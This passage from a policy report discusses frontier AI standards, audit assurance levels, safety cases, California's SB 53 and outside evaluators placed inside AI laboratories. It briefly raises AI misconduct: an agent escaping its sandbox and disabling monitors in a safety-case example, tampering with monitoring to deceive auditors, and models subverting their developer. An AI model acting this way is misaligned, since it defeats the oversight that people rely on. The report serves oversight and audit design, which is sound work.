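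李 reports that some people fear the new body will become a barrier to entry. Developers of open models have particular reason to worry. Meta and many open-model developers would probably not be in the first round of assessments, but the standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. They could then have to pass tests they had no part in writing, which would be a serious disadvantage if passing became a condition of selling in the United States, as Hassabis proposed.

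Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, and that OpenAI thinks the discussions should cover both open and closed models. Neither position gives open-model developers a vote. The remedy is to let them help write the tests. Exempting capable open models would be a mistake, because nobody can withdraw open models after release, which is a good safety reason to test them strictly.

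Antitrust law is a more immediate problem. Competitors who agree to hold back a product can break the law even if they believe the public benefits. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said safety work needn't wait for one.

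An open procedure reduces this risk. Under a 2004 law, American courts have to weigh the benefits of a standards body's work before condemning it, and a body that notifies the government in advance faces lower damages. To qualify, the body must be open and balanced and allow appeals. The protection doesn't extend to the companies that take part, so they must still be careful what they agree on. A common format for test reports leaves each company free to decide when to release a model, but a shared rule against training beyond a certain point directly restricts output. The companies would be much safer if a legislature made that rule.

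Reports of the Standards Authority plan mention no powers to punish a member. Hassabis expects developers to take part partly for prestige, because being tested would show that they were at the frontier. This may well attract companies, but it gives them no reason to stay after a bad result. OpenAI has promised to build voluntary standards "with or without government support". Starting without the government is reasonable, but keeping it out permanently would leave companies to enforce the rules against themselves. In the meantime, contracts could help if members agreed to publish every failed test and pay a penalty for withholding one.

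These objections are strongest against danger thresholds and risk limits, because a small change in a number could decide whether a company may release its main product. A company gains little by slanting the wording of a reporting format, so the objections are weakest there.

### A route for each draft

| Draft | Where to take it first | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Test report | NIST's consultation on uplift, open until 22 February 2027 | A technical specification from SC 42 |
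| Incident report | ISO/IEC 25870 for the contents of the notice; Australia's consultation for the duties and deadlines | A technical specification on searches and near-misses |
| Scope | Submit it with the test report, not alone | Yearly revision of the compute figures |
| Autonomous cyberattack test | A joint trial by CAISSI and AISI | An annex to the technical specification, with an expiry date |
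| Acceptable risk | A legislature for the limit; an ISO workshop for the method | A standard, once an authority has set a limit |

**Test report.** NIST's consultation is the quickest place to submit the clause, and commenting is free. A technical specification makes more sense than a full standard because the committee would revisit it within three years, and by then developers will know which items are useless or missing. The signatories of the White House accord could adopt the clause as an internal standard immediately.

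The **incident report** draft most needs a law behind it, because it mainly benefits outsiders such as Services Australia, which have no contract with the developer. An industry body could make its members notify each other, but it would have less reason to make them notify a victim who might sue. If the Standards Authority launches, its incident rules should use the same data fields as ISO/IEC 25870, so that developers don't have to file two different reports.

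A committee can't judge a scope clause without knowing which duties it triggers. If the only duty is to produce a test report, delegations will probably accept a wide scope, including the lower compute threshold. They would object much more strongly if that scope also triggered the risk limit. The drafters should therefore first propose the version that requires only a test report.

**Autonomous cyberattack test.** Nobody has tested whether twenty target systems and a trigger of two successes are the right numbers, and an ISO ballot is a poor way to find better ones. CAISSI and AISI could run the test on models from several developers, keep the targets secret and publish the error rates. If Britain lost access to American models, CAISSI could continue alone, but other countries would have less reason to trust the result.

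**Acceptable risk.** An open workshop of insurers, safety engineers, regulators and critics of the industry could try out the method in this draft, worded as recommendations ("should") instead of requirements ("shall"). The industry body is the wrong place for the draft, because its members would be choosing how much danger they may impose on everyone else. Australia's government could set the first limit, since it is already writing a law and hasn't chosen its thresholds. If it doesn't want to choose a number, it could at least require each developer to publish its own.

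## Judging whether a developer conforms

A developer can adopt all the draft clauses without following them, so someone has to check that it does. This check is called conformity assessment, and it uses testing, inspection, audit or certification to show that an organisation or product meets a standard. For AI developers, the usual method so far is certification against ISO/IEC 42001.

### What a certificate establishes

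Certifiers such as Schellman, which certified Anthropic, read policies, interview staff and sample records to check that a company runs the management system the standard requires. A certificate normally lasts three years, and the certifier makes a shorter visit in each year between full audits.

Certifiers must also meet standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1 covers all bodies that certify management systems and bars them from advising a client on the system they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, adds requirements for those that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, according to ISO (2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), the catalogue page for the British edition, describes this as a new market in which certifiers' staff need specific competence. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025) lists the special challenges as ethics, data quality, risk and transparency.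 An auditor could know all four subjects well and still be unable to judge the quality of a virology test.

A developer can therefore hold a valid certificate even though its model is dangerous. Suppose a developer decides to accept a 10% chance that its next model will help someone carry out a biological attack. It writes the figure down, has management approve it and reviews it every year. The certifier could object if the approval was missing, but the standard has no clause it could cite to object to the 10% figure itself.

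The model may also be newer than the last visit. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow about sevenfold between yearly visits.

### What a frontier audit adds

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety and security claims. It calls for audits of the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. An audit might cover the main chatbot but miss an internal model with wider permissions. It might approve a filter that the developer relaxes a week later, or test a model only in chat, where it refuses dangerous requests that it helps with when software splits the work into many steps. It might also find that the public service is secure but overlook model weights stored on a badly protected server. The Medicare breach illustrates the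 first problem, because the agent used an unreleased model in an internal evaluation, and an audit of OpenAI's public products would have missed that model.

Auditors therefore need access to unreleased models, model versions without safeguards, computing records, incident reports and staff. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. Few organisations have experts in every risk area, so a lead auditor would hire specialists, such as experts in biological weapons, and take responsibility for the whole result.

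Independence is harder to arrange. The lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and the audit fee shouldn't depend on the findings. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's fees counts as a threat to the firm's independence. There are so few frontier developers that a firm that audits only them could hardly stay below either threshold.

Confidential findings need protection too. Auditors can work on the developer's premises or on its monitored laptops, but attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors also need to keep their test questions from the developer, which could train its model on them.

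Finally, a finding should lapse when the model, its safeguards or its use changes materially. There is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material.

Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit:

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Any deliberate concealment, and abilities that take skill to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 |
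| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Removable safeguards, samples of training logs, staff in several departments | Hidden training runs and problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, processes and decisions | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

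The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 soon for the leaders. In January, its contributors thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began at once. Many of them work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in increasing demand. The levels are still useful, because "audited" can otherwise mean anything from three weeks with a chatbot to three years inside the company. But AAL-1 and AAL-2 both assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor, which makes them a poor basis for a decision when the company has billions of dollars at stake.

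### Safety cases

An auditor who has test results still has to decide whether they show that the system is safe. A safety case is a step-by-step argument that the evidence justifies using a system for a particular purpose in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

A developer might claim that its staff can use a new agent without it breaking into outside systems. It could argue that the agent can't leave its sandbox and that, if it did, monitors would stop it in time. The evidence would include the results of attacks on the sandbox and the share of escape attempts the monitors miss. A reader can then challenge each step, for instance by asking whether the agent could disable the monitors while escaping.

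*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares frontier safety cases with established practice. Safety engineers start the case when they start designing the system, and they keep a hazard log, which lists each danger and what they did about it. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the team updates the case until the system goes out of service.

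Most safety cases for frontier AI start much later, with a finished model and tests that found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues object that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash when pilots tested it. A frontier case should therefore cover earlier choices, such as what to leave out of the training data. They also criticise the suggestion that arguments based on a company's culture matter only for weaker systems, since a careful organisation probably matters more as models become more dangerous. In one published template, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument for why that evidence is enough.

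Ryan Greenblatt, another critic, thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case largely means collecting evidence throughout development. They are probably right about the method, but Greenblatt's worry applies to any document a team writes to get permission to release a model. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety", an argument that only justifies a decision already made.

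Feakins and colleagues also oppose turning the arguments themselves into fixed rules, because a good case depends on its context. A standard could instead require a developer to start the case before training, name the risk owner and give an argument for every claim. An auditor could check these requirements, but judging the quality of the arguments would still take an expert.

### "Trust but verify" in California

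*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* introduced the phrase "trust but verify" for the approach behind SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes how the approach is meant to work. The state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check the developers' claims. Each year of disclosures should give legislators better evidence for the next law.

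Large developers must disclose more than safety frameworks and incident reports. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a report on its capabilities, limits and safety assessment results. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

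Verification is less developed. The state can penalise false statements, and the law protects employees who report serious risks, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. An official who reads that a model failed every biology test has no routine way to check the claim. The Carnegie report concludes that California must strengthen its evaluation ecosystem, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. The pool of experts is small. For example, of the people who worked on the report, one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

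Two laws from September 2026 begin to fill the gap. From 2029, only registered auditors may check compliance with California's AI laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked at the developer and was responsible for what is being audited. Organizations in a voluntary higher tier, called "independent verification organizations", must also demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. Auditors can reuse work done for ISO/IEC 42001 after checking what it leaves out.

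Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. The expert panel that reported in November proposed that the state write standards and require independent testing from training onwards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature returns on 7 December.

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology warns in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the registration law, thinks strong legal requirements can prevent testing for show. The risk of minimal compliance is real, but even a minimal audit is an improvement if the developer wouldn't otherwise allow one. Letting auditors widen their scope when they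 find something suspicious would also make it harder for developers to predict what the minimum will be.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November), he proposed including such evaluators in legislation, citing as precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

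Six METR employees now have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise in public. Other evaluators get less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the six employees' work.

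OpenAI's four evaluators are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developer and that models haven't tried to do so in internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. The terms also limit what Apollo can publish. If an employee tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

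Evaluators on the premises can see things a visitor would miss, such as a test that staff quietly repeat until the model passes. But Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank can't choose its supervisor or send it away. Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators admit to being careful because they want companies to let them back in. Before 2008, sellers of bonds could similarly shop around for a favourable rating. Companies and governments could instead pay evaluators from a common fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed, but this would work only if the fund, not the developer, also chose the evaluator.

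### Boards that set audit standards

The auditors also need oversight. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets standards for the auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can bar them. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit body for frontier AI. The government would approve its standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

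California considered a similar approach. An earlier draft of one of the September laws would have created a state commission to write audit standards, with a minimum level for legal compliance and an advanced level for emerging best practice, according to the California State Assembly. In the final version, the state's Government Operations Agency sets the criteria for the higher tier of auditors. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would also certify auditors, but the companies being audited would control it. A public board is better placed to certify auditors, provided it can pay enough to attract people who understand the models.

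### An audit of the clause on acceptable risk

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that has reached the lower of two biological thresholds. As in the earlier example, the risk limit is 0.01 additional attacks a year, and the safeguards have to remove about 98% of the increase. The developer's safeguard score for this is the 95% upper limit on the share of skilled attackers who eventually get through, which must be no more than 2%. It reports that none of 150 attackers succeeded, which puts the upper limit just below 2%.

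The auditor can't be the independent assessor who made the separate risk estimate, because it would then be checking its own work. It starts by requesting these documents:

| Requirement | Document | What the auditor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| a), b) | Every saved version of the thresholds and scores | Dates before training, and no loosening once testing began |
| c) | The estimates of attempts, success rates and safeguards | A range, a source and a named author for each |
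| d) | Raw results of the trial with people and of the attack test | Excluded results, and the exact model version |
| e) | The assessor's estimate and the message that delivered it | Whether the assessor sent it before seeing the developer's |
| f) | Minutes of the stage review | Who decided, and which results they had seen |
| g) | The list of rejected safeguards | A cost and a reason for each |

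It also needs a list of all the developer's models, since the limit applies to their combined risk. Computing records can reveal a model missing from the list.

Reviewers have had this kind of access before. METR (2025) used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees to review a pilot risk report from Anthropic. In its review of a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed whether the redactions were justified.

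The auditor then interviews the author of each estimate, the person who approved the stage review, and several testers without their managers present. Whoever estimated 50 attempts a year should be able to explain what evidence would change that figure. The testers should remember roughly when they first reported results, and the auditor can compare their answers with the dates on the files.

Finally, the auditor repeats the attack test on the version the developer plans to release, using 20 new attackers it chooses itself. Twenty attackers are too few to confirm a success rate of 2%, but enough to expose a badly run test. If a fifth of attackers could actually get through, at least one of the 20 would succeed about 99% of the time.

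If no attacker gets past the safeguards and the records are in order, the auditor reports that the developer conforms, and the release can go ahead. The auditor names the model version and the safeguards in the report, which lapses if the developer materially changes either.

If one of 170 attackers succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate rises to about 2.8%, so the developer no longer meets its score and can't release the model. It could test 66 more attackers, and if all of them failed, the limit would fall below 2% again. It would have to fix that number in advance, because a developer that keeps testing until it passes may pass by luck. If it changes the safeguards instead, the old results come from a different system, and it needs to test about 150 new attackers. The auditor should also find out whether other people could copy the successful method, because 2.8% would then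 be far too low as an upper limit.

**The developer changed the score.** The saved versions show that the limit rose from 1% to 2% two days after the first results arrived. This breaks requirement b), so the original 1% limit still applies. The developer's test can't show that the system meets that limit, because showing a rate below 1% requires about 300 attackers without a success. The auditor refuses to confirm conformity, informs the board and any responsible authority, and checks the records of the company's other models.

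### Signs of a paper exercise

A score that changes after the results are known is the clearest warning sign, but a developer can hide the change by deleting old versions. The auditor should therefore be suspicious if the earliest file dates from the week before the audit, or if the hazard log hasn't changed since last year even though the models have new tools.

Suppose the upper estimates for five models in a row fall between 0.0095 and 0.0099, just below the limit of 0.01. This proves nothing by itself, because engineers legitimately design to a limit, but earlier drafts of the estimates would show whether the developer improved the safeguards or only changed the assumptions. An assessor can also ask when a test result last delayed something. If a company has released many models and can't name an example, either it has been very lucky or it doesn't use the tests to make decisions.

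Some companies keep more than one set of rules. Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a developer will write one document for the law and another for real use. A company can also have an innocent reason for keeping two documents, since the law prescribes particular contents. The auditor can ask the engineer in charge of the next training run which document they follow, then ask to see the last decision they made under it.
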